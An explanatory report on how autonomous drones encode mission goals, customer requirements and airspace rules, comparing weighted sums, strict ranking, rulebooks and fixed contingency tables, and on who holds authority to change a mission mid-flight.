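# How autonomous aircraft handle mission goals, customer requirements and airspace rules, and who decides when a mission changes

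## What a mission consists of, and who has a say in it

An autonomous aircraft can plan and fly some or all of its route without a person steering it. Most carry no crew, and most people call them drones. They deliver parcels and medical supplies, inspect wind turbines, survey farmland and search for survivors after disasters. Drones under 25 kilograms already make commercial deliveries in several countries, and some companies are testing much larger ones to carry freight between regional airports.

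Each flight has a mission, which is a set of goals with conditions attached. Some conditions come from whoever ordered the flight, some from aviation law, and some from the physical limits of the aircraft. Before take-off, planners can usually find a plan that satisfies all of them. If the weather then worsens, an engine weakens or an authority closes some airspace, it may no longer be possible to meet every goal and condition, and a person or a piece of software has to decide which to change or drop.

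### A cargo flight from A to B

*Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes an invented but realistic cargo drone flight. (UAS stands for "unmanned aircraft system", the aircraft together with the equipment that controls it.) The drone carries goods from a small airport, A, to another airport, B. On the way it must cross a motorway, avoid the no-fly zones around wind parks and cope with the weather. If something goes wrong, it may land at a third airport, C, its designated alternate. Otherwise, it flies back to A after the delivery for its next load. The scenario has no customer, so this report adds a clinic near B that has ordered medicines and wants them by noon.

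Now an accident on the motorway brings in rescue helicopters, and the drone cannot cross there without endangering their crews and the people at the scene. A storm that may be too strong for the aircraft is also moving towards the route. The drone could circle until the helicopters leave, but that burns fuel, and the storm might arrive in the meantime. Diverting to A or C would be safe, but returning to A would leave the clinic without its medicines, and landing at C would leave both the medicines and the aircraft at the wrong airport. A longer route around the accident might still get the drone to B before noon if the storm holds off.

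### Who may demand what

As the customer, the clinic can require the company that flies the drone to deliver the right goods to the right place by the agreed time, and to meet other conditions, such as using a drop zone clear of people. These requirements don't give the clinic the power to order the aircraft through a storm.

In aviation terms, the company is the operator. US law calls the authority to start, conduct and end a flight "operational control". *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM International, stresses that this authority belongs to the operator, usually an organisation, and that pilots and dispatchers exercise it on the organisation's behalf. An operator may choose when, where and how to fly, within the law and the limits of the aircraft. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU)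 2019/947*, anyone who wants to fly a drone of 25 kilograms or more, or to fly one out of sight, must generally assess the risks and obtain an authorisation first. The UK version of this regulation requires the operator to set procedures and limits that suit the type of operation and its risk.

The remote pilot is responsible for one or more uncrewed aircraft in flight. Nagarajan and colleagues expect that one pilot will often look after many aircraft, for economic reasons. A pilot who is responsible for a flight can reasonably ask for a working radio link, an accurate picture of the situation and the power to intervene. The European Commission's legal definition of "autonomous operation" covers only flights in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. By that definition, the drone on its way to B is not operating autonomously if a pilot can still call it back, however much of the planning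 and flying it does alone. Engineers tend to use the word more loosely, treating autonomy as a matter of degree.

In the United States, the remote pilot's role is in dispute. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules for routine flights "beyond visual line of sight" (BVLOS), meaning too far away for the pilot to see the aircraft. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, certified operators would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. DroneUp, a US drone delivery company, "unequivocally opposes" dropping the remote pilot and argues that a vague new title weakens the accountability that older aviation roles have provided for decades. The proposal is not yet law. *FAA Approaches December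 Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under federal review since July, with a statutory deadline of 7 December.

The manufacturer also has a say, because it designs and tests the aircraft and states the limits for flying it safely. One of those limits is the weather in which the drone must turn away from the storm, so the manufacturer has already shaped the decision at the motorway. It may require operators to respect these limits. Blanks and colleagues argue that operators who answer for automated decisions need, in turn, some insight into how the software makes them and a way to configure it to their own procedures. They also point out that as software takes over choices pilots and dispatchers used to make, the manufacturer's product will in effect be running part of the operation.

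The aviation authority can refuse permission, attach conditions to it and close airspace. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) describes the agency's approach as a "safety continuum" that balances risk to the public against the rigour of oversight. The European Commission requires risk assessments to propose a target level of safety equivalent to that of crewed aviation, and national authorities authorise operations only if they consider the risks adequately mitigated.

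Other airspace users want the drone to stay out of their way. The helicopter crews over the motorway have good reason to want this, whether a person or a computer is steering the drone. In July 2026 a drone struck a Los Angeles police helicopter while first responders were fighting a brush fire. The helicopter had to land at Van Nuys Airport, with minor damage and no reported injuries, according to Police1's *Drone crashes into LAPD helicopter as first responders fight brush fire* (2026).

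The United States has not settled when crewed aircraft have priority over drones. Under the FAA proposal, drones would give way to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B radio, so a rescue helicopter with a working transmitter would have priority over the cargo drone. But Ryan notes that crewed aircraft without such equipment would, in some circumstances, have to give way to drones. This would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in certain classes of controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. DroneUp, which might gain from the change, opposes it for uncontrolled airspace and would prefer that all crewed aircraft carry equipment that makes them visible to drones.

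People on the ground have the least say during a flight. The European Commission calls them "uninvolved persons" if they take no part in the operation or do not know the operator's safety instructions. A motorist in the queue behind the accident, for example, cannot ask the drone to fly around them. The rules compensate for this before the flight. The operator's risk assessment must consider how far the people at risk can judge and control that risk, and a ground buffer surrounds the planned flight volume in case the aircraft strays. Blanks and colleagues mention that some people object to more than the danger and simply do not want drones flying over their houses.

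Some of these demands matter more than others, so planners can write them as hard constraints, which no acceptable plan may break, or soft constraints, which a plan may break with a penalty. Writing the constraints down does not settle who applies them when events make the plan unworkable. Blanks and colleagues distinguish three things: authority, the power to decide; responsibility, the duty to see a task through; and accountability, the obligation to answer for what happened. NASA researchers argue in a 2025 technical memorandum that people may delegate authority and responsibility to a fully automated system, but that accountability must stay with people, individually or as an organisation. On this view, an operator can let software choose between B and C but would still have to explain the choice to the clinic. An ASTM standard, last updated in July 2026, covers how to analyse whether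 a person or machine has the authority to match its responsibilities, but gives no guidance on which responsibilities should go to machines.

### What upsets the plan, and what can follow

Nagarajan and colleagues sort the events that a mission system must handle into three kinds. The environment may change, for example when a storm builds, a crewed aircraft appears on the flight path, an authority declares a new no-fly zone, or a road accident puts more people under the route. The aircraft may lose performance because an engine is failing, a cargo mechanism jams, or the radio connection through which people command it drops (lost link). Or a goal may become unavailable because something blocks the runway at B, the alternate closes, or people walk into the drop zone.

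A single event can fall under two of these headings. If the storm reaches B and shuts the airport, the environment has changed and the goal can no longer be achieved. Lost link is unusual because the aircraft may fly as well as before, but the remote pilot can no longer take part in the decision.

The response may be strategic or tactical. A strategic response changes the goals by dropping, adding or reordering them, or by aborting the mission. A tactical response is an immediate reaction that does not first change the goals. Turning to avoid a helicopter and then resuming course for B is tactical, while giving up B for C is strategic. Nagarajan and colleagues class an emergency landing as tactical. Although it stops the drone from reaching B, it fits their definition because the drone reacts before the goals are reconsidered. They add that a tactical response will usually require a strategic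 one too, depending on how far the aircraft has departed from its original mission.

Applied to the flight from A to B, the possible outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | On the flight from A to B | Effect on the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The helicopters leave before the drone reaches the motorway, and it flies on | None |
| Wait | The drone circles short of the motorway | None at first, though the noon deadline may pass |
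| Reroute | It crosses the motorway well away from the accident | None, if fuel and time allow |
| Drop a goal | With a second delivery on its list, it skips one and makes the other | One delivery fewer |
| Divert | It lands at C with the medicines on board | The delivery fails or waits for other transport |
| Return | It flies back to A | The delivery fails, but the operator can try again |
| Land at once | It comes down on the nearest usable ground | All remaining goals lapse |
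| End the flight deliberately | It crashes where it is least likely to hurt anyone | All remaining goals lapse, and the aircraft may be lost |

Real systems often have fewer options to choose from. Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024), in *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, simulated battery-powered aircraft flying between city landing sites. At each step, their software chose whether to continue to the planned destination, divert to another site or return to the point of departure. The choice depended on remaining power, wind, the performance of the navigation system, no-fly zones and the number of people below. The software could not choose to wait for a hazard to pass or to drop one delivery to save another.

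### When delivery and survival compete

The choice is harder in some missions than in others. Nagarajan and colleagues compare three uses for medium and large drones, examining how much mission success competes with the aircraft's survival in each.

In the simplest of them, a drone carries spare parts from the German mainland to an offshore wind farm. It asks the wind farm operator for permission to enter, chooses from a list of available routes, and flies laps while it waits if the turbine is not ready to receive it. If something goes seriously wrong, the drone can only return home or, as a last resort, deliberately crash into the sea to spare people and turbines. The choice is simple because a faulty drone should not fly among the turbines and the only safe landing is back on shore. The ecological harm of a crash at sea is a further reason to put the aircraft before the delivery.

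Regional cargo, as in the example of A and B, leaves more room for judgement because there are places to land along the way and ground services can report weather, traffic and closures. Each report may change whether the drone should continue or take a safer option. The drone that should wait for the helicopters at eleven o'clock may have to head for C ten minutes later, when the forecast worsens.

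Mission success and aircraft survival conflict most sharply in humanitarian aid. After a flood or a hurricane, a late delivery can cost lives. The drone may have to visit several drop sites, or find the people in need before it can deliver anything, with no airport at the other end and little outside help. People who need the cargo may also crowd the drop zone and make it unsafe to release the load. A deliberate crash is ruled out because nobody knows of a safe place for one and relief workers may need the aircraft for the next load. The two aims therefore overlap in part, since losing the aircraft would also prevent later deliveries. All three cases are design scenarios, so the comparison rests on engineering judgement and not on flight records, although the energy company RWE has begun early cargo flights to wind farms in the North and Baltic Seas.

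### Who should change the mission

Alvarez and colleagues divide the handling of such events into three steps: preparing a set of responses, choosing one and carrying it out. The dispute is mainly about the second step. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) illustrates the alternatives with an underwater vehicle that has four points to visit and falls behind schedule. If a person operates the vehicle, that person decides to skip a stop. A semi-autonomous vehicle finds its own way between points, but the operator rearranges them. A fully autonomous vehicle reschedules its tasks and changes their priority by itself. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the remote pilot of a drone today usually changes the plan from the ground, by entering a new one or picking one from a list.

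There are three main views on who should make strategic changes. One is that the operator should write every response before the flight and get the authority's approval, so that the aircraft only has to match events to procedures in the air. Another is that a person should decide at the time, because command authority, the power to decide what the flight does, belongs with someone who can answer for the result. The third, which Nagarajan and colleagues favour, is that the aircraft should weigh its goals and change them within limits set by people, since the people on the ground may lack a link to the aircraft, or the information or time to choose well.

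## How goals, customer requirements and airspace rules are written for a machine

For the software on board, the flight from A to B begins as a list. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the usual flight plan as a series of waypoints, each with a latitude, a longitude, an altitude, and a time or speed at which the aircraft should pass it. Every waypoint has a flight behaviour, such as taking off, flying past, loitering or landing. It may also have a task, such as dropping cargo or taking a photograph. The mission management system, which is the software that runs the plan, flies to a waypoint, carries out the behaviour, has the payload equipment do the task and moves on to the next. A simplified plan for the medicines might look like this:

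| Waypoint | Position | Time | Behaviour | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airport A | 10:30 | Take off | None |
| 2 | Motorway crossing | 11:00 | Fly past | None |
| 3 | North of the wind park | 11:20 | Fly past | Send arrival time to B |
| 4 | Airport B | 11:40 | Land | Unload medicines |

The clinic's noon deadline influenced the planned arrival time of 11:40 but does not appear in the plan itself. If the drone runs late, the software therefore can't determine from the plan whether landing at 12:10 would be a nuisance or a failure. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, most work on planning for a single drone assumes that every task must be completed unless a contingency prevents it, and the best route often determines the order of tasks. To decide whether to skip a task, the software would also need a measure of how much each one matters.

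The plan usually comes with a description of where the aircraft may fly, or the software looks this up in a separate database. Before accepting a plan, the system can check the route against permitted volumes, no-fly zones and limits on the risk to people below. If the route fails, the system prompts the operator for a new plan or proposes small changes for the operator to approve. An operator can also send new segments during the flight, but the aircraft then needs a safe way to wait for them, such as a holding pattern.

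In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues start from the frameworks the US military uses to keep its own people within doctrine and ethics. They express missions in an "Autonomous Vehicle Command Language" and want humans to be able to understand the plans and constraints, which they consider necessary for ethical responsibility and liability.

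### How airspace rules reach the aircraft

A self-driving car can read many of its rules from lane markings and signs. The air has no such markings, and *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (Mishra and Palanisamy, 2023) says that it also has no established lanes or speed zones yet for dense drone traffic. A drone therefore has to receive airspace rules as data, in the form of coordinates, heights and times.

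The simplest example is a geofence, a boundary drawn in coordinates around a place the aircraft must not enter. A geo-cage is a similar boundary around the area the aircraft must stay inside. The software compares the aircraft's position with the boundary throughout the flight and can start a contingency procedure if the aircraft gets too close.

In the European Union, national authorities draw the zones, and Regulation 2019/947 requires them to publish each zone and its period of validity in a common digital format. Further conditions depend on the flight's risk. *Towards the Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Traffic Management Systems (UTMs)* (Spalas, 2024) summarises the three categories: "open" flights need no authorisation beforehand, "specific" flights do, and "certified" flights require certification of both the drone and its operator. The cargo drone is too heavy for the open category, so its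 operator would also have to write the conditions of its authorisation into the plan.

An EU member state can designate airspace shared by many drones as "U-space". Regulation (EU) 2021/664 then requires operators to get each flight there authorised by a digital service provider. The operator submits its intended flight as blocks of airspace with start and end times, and the provider accepts the request if no other authorised flight overlaps with it in both space and time. Suppose the cargo drone's operator has reserved the block over the motorway from 10:58 to 11:04, and a survey drone's operator then requests the same block from 11:02 to 11:10. The requests overlap by two minutes. Those of equal priority are handled first come, first served, so the survey operator must choose another time or route. A search and rescue flight would have had priority over both. The provider must also keep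 checking the authorisations it has granted against new restrictions and reports of crewed aircraft, and amend or withdraw them if necessary. If the airspace over the motorway accident were closed, the cargo drone's operator could find out this way.

Part 107, the US rule for small drones in force since 2016, still requires the pilot to be able to see the aircraft. The FAA grants exceptions through waivers and has issued thousands, according to its *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025). The proposed Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case approval. Drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet above the ground and take off from access-controlled sites, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Operators would need FAA approval for each area where they want to fly and would have to estimate the number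 of daily flights. Before a flight, they would assess hazards and read NOTAMs, the official notices of closures and other dangers. "Automated data service providers" would help keep drones clear of each other and of crewed aircraft. These providers could be independent companies or part of the operator.

Right of way is harder to reduce to coordinates because it depends on what another aircraft is doing. To apply the FAA's proposed rule, software would have to know whether the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative, whether it is taking off or landing, what kind of airspace it is in, and how densely populated the area below is. A programmer could write the rule in a line or two, but the software may get these facts wrong. A helicopter whose transmitter has failed looks the same by radio as one that never had a transmitter, so the drone could gain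 the right of way without the helicopter's crew knowing. In *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened public comment, the FAA asks whether the alternative devices can warn their users of such a failure. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the original proposal discussed right of way, and some commenters objected that rules that vary by area would confuse people. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B on crewed aircraft below 500 feet but did not propose it, citing cost. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

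All of this data can go out of date during a flight. A drone that loses its link at 10:50 will reach the motorway with a map from before the accident. It may detect the helicopters with its own sensors, but its map will not show that the airspace is closed.

### Who sets a requirement and who may waive it

Several parties set the requirements on a delivery, and each can usually waive its own. In the table below, the drop-zone check and the wind farm's permission come from the missions that Nagarajan and colleagues describe. The other rows are typical examples, and the details vary by country and contract.

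| Requirement | Who sets it | Hard or soft | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver by noon | Customer | Soft if a late delivery is still useful, otherwise hard | Customer |
| Keep the medicines between 2 and 8 °C | Customer, following the approved storage conditions | Hard | Nobody during the flight; a pharmacist may judge afterwards whether the medicines are usable |
| Release cargo only over a clear drop zone | Operator, often as a condition of its authorisation | Hard | Aviation authority, before the flight |
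| Limit noise over a village | Local authority, or operator by agreement with residents | Hard if it is law, soft if it is a promise | Whoever set the limit |
| Do not film private gardens | Privacy law | Hard | The people concerned, by consent |
| Stay out of closed airspace | Aviation authority | Hard | The authority, or whoever controls the closed area on its behalf |
| Get permission before entering a wind farm | Wind farm operator | Hard | Wind farm operator |
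| Land with an energy reserve | Aviation rules, manufacturer and operator | Hard in planning, though the aircraft may use the reserve in trouble | Authority for a legal minimum; operator for any margin it added |

The company flying the drone has to meet all of these requirements but can waive very few. It can miss the noon deadline without the clinic's consent and pay whatever the contract demands, but no payment would let it enter closed airspace. Both conditions may end up as numbers in the same planning program, which can't account for this difference unless someone writes it in.

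If every condition must be met, there may be no acceptable plan. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), an early paper on this problem, notes that conventional methods then report failure, although robots often face missions they cannot complete in full. A failure report is little help to an aircraft already in the air. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, developed for self-driving cars, that ranks all possible outcomes, even if all of them are bad, instead of treating any plan as infeasible.

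### Conditions about order and time

Some requirements concern when things happen, or in what order. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a situation develops. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). In one version, signal temporal logic, the statements concern measured quantities such as position or temperature, and an operator can carry a time interval. If the clock starts at take-off at 10:30 and counts in minutes, four of the conditions above become:

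- G (outside the closed zone)
- F[0, 90] (landed at B)
- G (cargo temperature between 2 and 8 °C)
- (outside the wind farm) U (permission received)

The drop-zone rule, "Do not release the cargo until the zone is clear", is better written as G (cargo released ⇒ zone clear), meaning that whenever the drone releases cargo, the zone is clear at that moment. Using U, as the word "until" suggests, would cause two problems. In the standard definition, the condition after U must come true at some point, so a drone that finds people in the zone, waits and takes the cargo home would break the rule even though it acted correctly. The formula would also allow a drone to see a clear zone, wait a minute and drop the cargo on someone who had walked in since.

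Older temporal logics normally show only whether a plan meets a condition. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses signal temporal logic because it also yields a number, called robustness, for how well the plan meets the condition. For the medicines, this can be the smallest margin to either temperature limit during the flight. If the cargo starts at 5 °C, the robustness is 0.5 if it warms to 7.5 °C and −1 if it warms to 9 °C. The planner turns negative values into a penalty, which is 0 for the first flight and 1 for the second.

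Someone still has to choose how to measure a violation. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car with a speed limit of 45 km/h. If the measure is 0 for obeying the limit and 1 for breaking it, a car that has to speed gains nothing by keeping the violation short or small. They prefer to count the time above the limit, or to multiply that time by the excess speed. Similarly, if the measure for a closed zone is only how deep the drone goes, five seconds at 50 metres inside the boundary gets the same score as a minute there. Halder and colleagues found this problem with cars leaving their lane and devised a measure that adds depth and duration, with an adjustable weight that sets how much each counts.

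Temporal logic defines what it means to meet each condition, but not which condition should give way when they can't all be met. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) criticises methods that join all the requirements into one formula, because these lose the requirements' unequal importance. By the standard definition, the robustness of several conditions joined by "and" is the lowest of their individual values, so being one degree too warm counts the same as being one minute late. The formulas may also be harder to read than they look, since user studies cited by Halder and colleagues cast doubt on whether people interpret them correctly.

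### Weighted sums

Suppose the drone has spent some time circling near the motorway and has two plans left. Plan P flies through the closed zone for 20 seconds and arrives on time. Plan Q goes round the zone, breaks no airspace rule and arrives 15 minutes late.

The most common way to compare them is to put a price on each violation and add up the prices. For a plan x, the total cost is

J(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x),

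where each r measures how far the plan violates one requirement and each w is the price, or weight, of one unit of that violation. At a cost of 1 per minute late and 0.5 per second in the closed zone, P costs 20 × 0.5 = 10 and Q costs 15 × 1 = 15. The planner chooses the breach.

The planner would choose Q at any breach penalty above 0.75 per second, but that threshold applies only when the delay is 15 minutes. At 0.8 per second, P's penalty is 16, so the planner would choose P again if Q were 17 minutes late. To rule this out, the penalty for a one-second breach must exceed the penalty for the longest possible delay. If delays can reach three hours and the software counts breaches in whole seconds, the breach penalty must be above 180 per second. The planner then always puts the airspace rule first, and the weights no longer express a trade-off.

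Halder and colleagues object that weights depend heavily on the situation, are easy to misinterpret and often require the designer to put unlike quantities on a common scale. In the example, the weights treat two seconds in closed airspace as equal to one minute of the clinic's time. Neither the clinic nor the operator had the right to agree to that trade-off, and the authority that closed the airspace may never see it.

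A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. Suppose a third plan, R, spends 12 seconds in the zone and arrives 8 minutes late. It is less late than Q and has a shorter breach than P. If each minute of lateness has a weight of 1, R beats P only if each second in the zone has a weight above 1, and beats Q only if that weight is below about 0.58. No weight meets both conditions, so the planner will never choose R, even if the operator and the authority would both have accepted it. R lies in a non-convex part of the Pareto front, the set of plans that no other plan beats on one measure without being worse on another.

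A weighted sum cannot express that one requirement always takes priority over another if the weights are fixed in advance and delays have no upper limit. It also requires a relative weight for every pair of requirements, including pairs that nobody knows how to compare.

### Strict ranking

The alternative is to rank the requirements and compare plans on the most important one first. The next requirement counts only if the plans tie. This method is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. With the closed zone ranked above lateness, P scores (20, 0) and Q scores (0, 15). Q wins because its first number is lower, and it would still win if it were three hours late.

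Strict ranking is useful for rules that no customer may override, but a lower-ranked requirement affects the choice only when plans tie on every higher one, and exact ties are rare. Halder and colleagues compare two plans that score (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2) on two requirements, where lower is better. Strict ranking selects the first plan because its first score is 0.001 lower, although its second score is fifty times as high. If the top rule were to minimise the risk to people on the ground, a planner using strict ranking would never let the drone take off, because staying on the ground is always a little safer.

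One remedy is to sort violations into bands and treat all violations within a band as equal. Halder and colleagues suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h may be practically the same, while exceeding it by 10 is much worse. Bands also make the calculation easier, because the planner can combine the band numbers into one large number, with the most important rule in the leading digits, and give it to ordinary optimisation software. However, the planner may now choose a plan that is slightly worse on the top rule because it does better on a lower one. The placement of the band edges also matters a great deal. If the first band for the closed zone ran from just above 0 to 10 seconds, breaches of 1 and 10 seconds would count as equal, but one of 10.1 seconds would count as worse than either.

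Another remedy is to set an acceptable level of risk for each rule. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, defines the cost of a plan under a rule as

e(x) = max{ρ(x) − γ, 0},

where ρ is the risk of violating the rule and γ is the threshold. Every plan at or below the threshold costs nothing under that rule, so the choice among them passes to the rules below it. With a threshold for risk to people on the ground, the drone may take off, and the delivery time can influence the route.

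The result depends on how the designer measures risk. Suppose a route passes close to the closed zone. In 95 flights out of 100 the drone stays outside, and in the other five the wind pushes it in for 40 seconds. The average breach is 2 seconds per flight, and the worst is 40 seconds. A third measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst cases, and for the worst tenth of flights it gives 20 seconds. If the limit is 5 seconds, the route is acceptable by the average but not by the other two measures. The person who chooses the measure therefore influences the flight as much as the person who ranks the rules.

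Even a good ranking of the rules does not ensure that the software finds the best plan. The usual method solves for the most important rule first, fixes the result and goes on to the next. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares this with a method that considers all the rules throughout, using recorded traffic from Waymo, the self-driving car company. In all 15 cases of a traffic-jam scenario, the rule-by-rule method stayed behind a braking vehicle, although the next lane was free and the other method could use it to pass. A drone with the same weakness might circle in front of a closed zone that it could fly around.

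A strict ranking, even with bands or thresholds, cannot let a large enough gain on a lower rule outweigh a small loss on a higher one. If a patient at the clinic would die without the medicines by noon, ranking the closed zone above lateness would still produce plan Q. The designer can add a higher rule about saving lives, but has to anticipate the case. A strict ranking also requires an order for every pair of rules, even where neither the law nor the customer specifies one.

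### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks to leave such questions open. A rulebook is a set of rules whose order of priority may be incomplete. One rule may rank above another, the two may rank equally, or they may be incomparable. Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of an incomparable pair.

Plan x is defined as at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. In the example, Q violates the delivery deadline more than P but violates the closed-zone rule less, and the closed-zone rule ranks higher, so Q is at least as good as P. P is not at least as good as Q, because P violates the closed-zone rule more and violates no higher-ranked rule less. Q is therefore strictly better.

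Suppose a fourth plan, U, avoids the closed zone and arrives on time but exceeds a noise limit over a village for two minutes. The rulebook ranks avoiding the zone above limiting both noise and lateness, but does not rank those two against each other. U and Q both beat P because they stay out of the zone. The rulebook therefore eliminates P, which the authority would not accept, but does not determine whether to choose Q, which makes the clinic wait, or U, which disturbs the villagers.

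A planner eventually needs one plan, so someone has to settle the comparisons that the rulebook leaves open. Censi and colleagues allow three changes: adding a priority between two rules, merging rules of equal rank into one, and adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these reverses an existing strict preference in the rulebook. Rules of equal rank can be merged using a weighted sum, but the weights cannot override a higher rule. A strict ranking is the special case in which the order is complete. Adding a new rule at the top can reverse earlier preferences, so if the authority introduces a new safety rule there, the operator can't assume that the old choices still stand.

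Wongpiromsarn notes that a programmer can always complete the order without contradicting the original rulebook, and that the best plan under the completed order is also among the best under the original. But if the programmer ranks noise above lateness just to get the software running, the drone will always choose Q over U, and neither the clinic nor the villagers will have had a say. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) instead handles incomparable objectives directly in the route search, where each plan is a path through a network and each rule gives the path a penalty.

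Censi and colleagues show in a test of their planner how much such an order can matter. They fed a self-driving car travelling at 9.5 metres per second false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and limited its braking so that it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, which gave the car more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. The team concludes that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set such priorities after an informed public debate. Their cars used about 15 rules at the time, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority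 groups.

Aviation has a clearer chain of authority than a city street, which should make the top of a drone's rulebook easier to write. The lower part is harder because its order depends on what customers, neighbours and the operator want. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some of the less critical rules and priorities from data. As with strict ranking, no improvement on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one. A rulebook also doesn't record who set a priority or who may waive it, so the operator has to record that information, the last column of the table, somewhere else.

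### Planning to break as little as possible

All three methods can be used for minimum-violation planning, which looks for the plan that breaks the rules least when no plan can satisfy them all. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives each rule a penalty and a priority, and aims for violations that a designer can formally justify. This is meant to let an operator explain afterwards why the aircraft gave up one requirement and kept another.

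Halder and colleagues' system first looks for a plan that satisfies every condition and may then try to repair one that fails. It searches for a plan with the smallest violation only if both attempts fail. A safety operator or an automated checking system should then approve that plan, because it breaks a rule on purpose. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

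If the clinic had said it could accept a delay of up to 20 minutes on the flight from A to B, Q would satisfy every condition and this procedure would not reach plan P. If the clinic insisted on noon, no plan would satisfy every condition, and the planner would have to choose between missing the deadline and entering the closed zone. If staying out of the closed zone ranked first, it would propose Q, and the person approving the plan would have to decide whether to accept a late delivery. With the weights from the earlier example, it would propose P, and the same person would have to decide whether to let a drone into airspace full of rescue helicopters.

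## The case for fixing every response before the flight

A minimum-violation planner decides during the flight how to get the medicines to B. Supporters of fixed procedures want the developer and the operator to make such decisions before take-off, with the aviation authority's approval.

Much of the argument is that other people need to know where the aircraft is going. Air traffic controllers constantly look ahead for conflicts, as Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues explain in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*. They cannot give instructions to a drone that has lost its link, so they have to move other aircraft out of its way, and to do that they need to know its path.

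Fixed responses are also easier to test. Usach, Vila and colleagues (2018), in *Architectural Design of a Safe Mission Manager for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, start from DO-178, the standard for critical aircraft software. Under this standard, a component that engineers cannot fully verify during design must not be able to harm safety. They therefore want developers to hardcode the list of conditions under which the aircraft ends its own flight, so that engineers can test it extensively.

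Crewed aviation already plans some emergency responses before the flight. Pastor, Royo and colleagues write in *In-Flight Contingency Management for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that manufacturers analyse likely emergencies beforehand and cover them in the aircraft's documentation. Unlike a pilot with a checklist, though, a drone following a fixed procedure cannot judge that the procedure does not fit the situation.

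### From trigger to fallback

A common way to prepare the responses is to analyse the risks of an operation and design a procedure for each, as Müller and Bauer describe in *Automated Mission Management of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems for Critical Events*. The result is a contingency table like the one below, which uses invented numbers for the flight from A to B.

| Trigger | Threshold | Action | Fallback if the action fails |
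|---|---|---|---|
| Low energy | Less than 30 minutes of flying time left on arrival at B | Divert to C | Fly to the nearest termination point and end the flight |
| Storm | Forecast or measured wind above the aircraft's limit | Return to A | Divert to C |
| Closed airspace | Closed zone less than 5 km ahead | Circle for up to 10 minutes | Divert to C |
| Lost link | No usable signal for 4 minutes | Keep to the route for 5 minutes, then divert to C | Fly to the nearest termination point and end the flight |
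| Straying | Aircraft leaves its planned flight volume | Turn back | End the flight at once |

In the row for low energy, for example, the software keeps estimating how long the drone could still fly after reaching B. At 10:55 a headwind cuts the estimate from 35 minutes to 28, so the drone turns towards C. If the wind strengthens and puts C out of reach, the drone heads for a termination point, a place where it can crash with little risk to anyone. Usach and colleagues want operators to choose termination points in unpopulated areas or at sea and list them in the mission plan, and they want controllers to keep other traffic away from them.

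Usach and colleagues use two thresholds for each problem. Crossing the "soft" threshold leaves enough margin to try a milder response, such as a diversion, while crossing the "hard" one leads straight to flight termination, for example by parachute. Separate software, the Safety Monitor, checks both thresholds and can end the flight without help from the rest of the mission software.

Detecting that a threshold has been crossed can be difficult. Usach and colleagues give the example of an aircraft without enough fuel to reach the airport. The fuel gauge and the navigation system may both be working and raise no alarm, so some part of the software has to combine their readings. Because sensors are also noisy, setting a threshold to catch more real problems produces more false alarms. The team assumes perfect detection in its model and leaves this uncertainty for later work. In the row for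 straying, a false position reading could destroy a healthy aircraft.

In the design by Usach and colleagues, the developer fixes which event in the table leads to which action, and the operator fills in details such as the landing sites and the routes to them. An operator who could rewrite the table for each mission could adapt it to local conditions, but they think specifying and verifying such logic is too much to expect of an operator. The aviation authority must approve the completed mission plan, because even a correct rule is dangerous if the landing site is bad.

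### When the radio link fails

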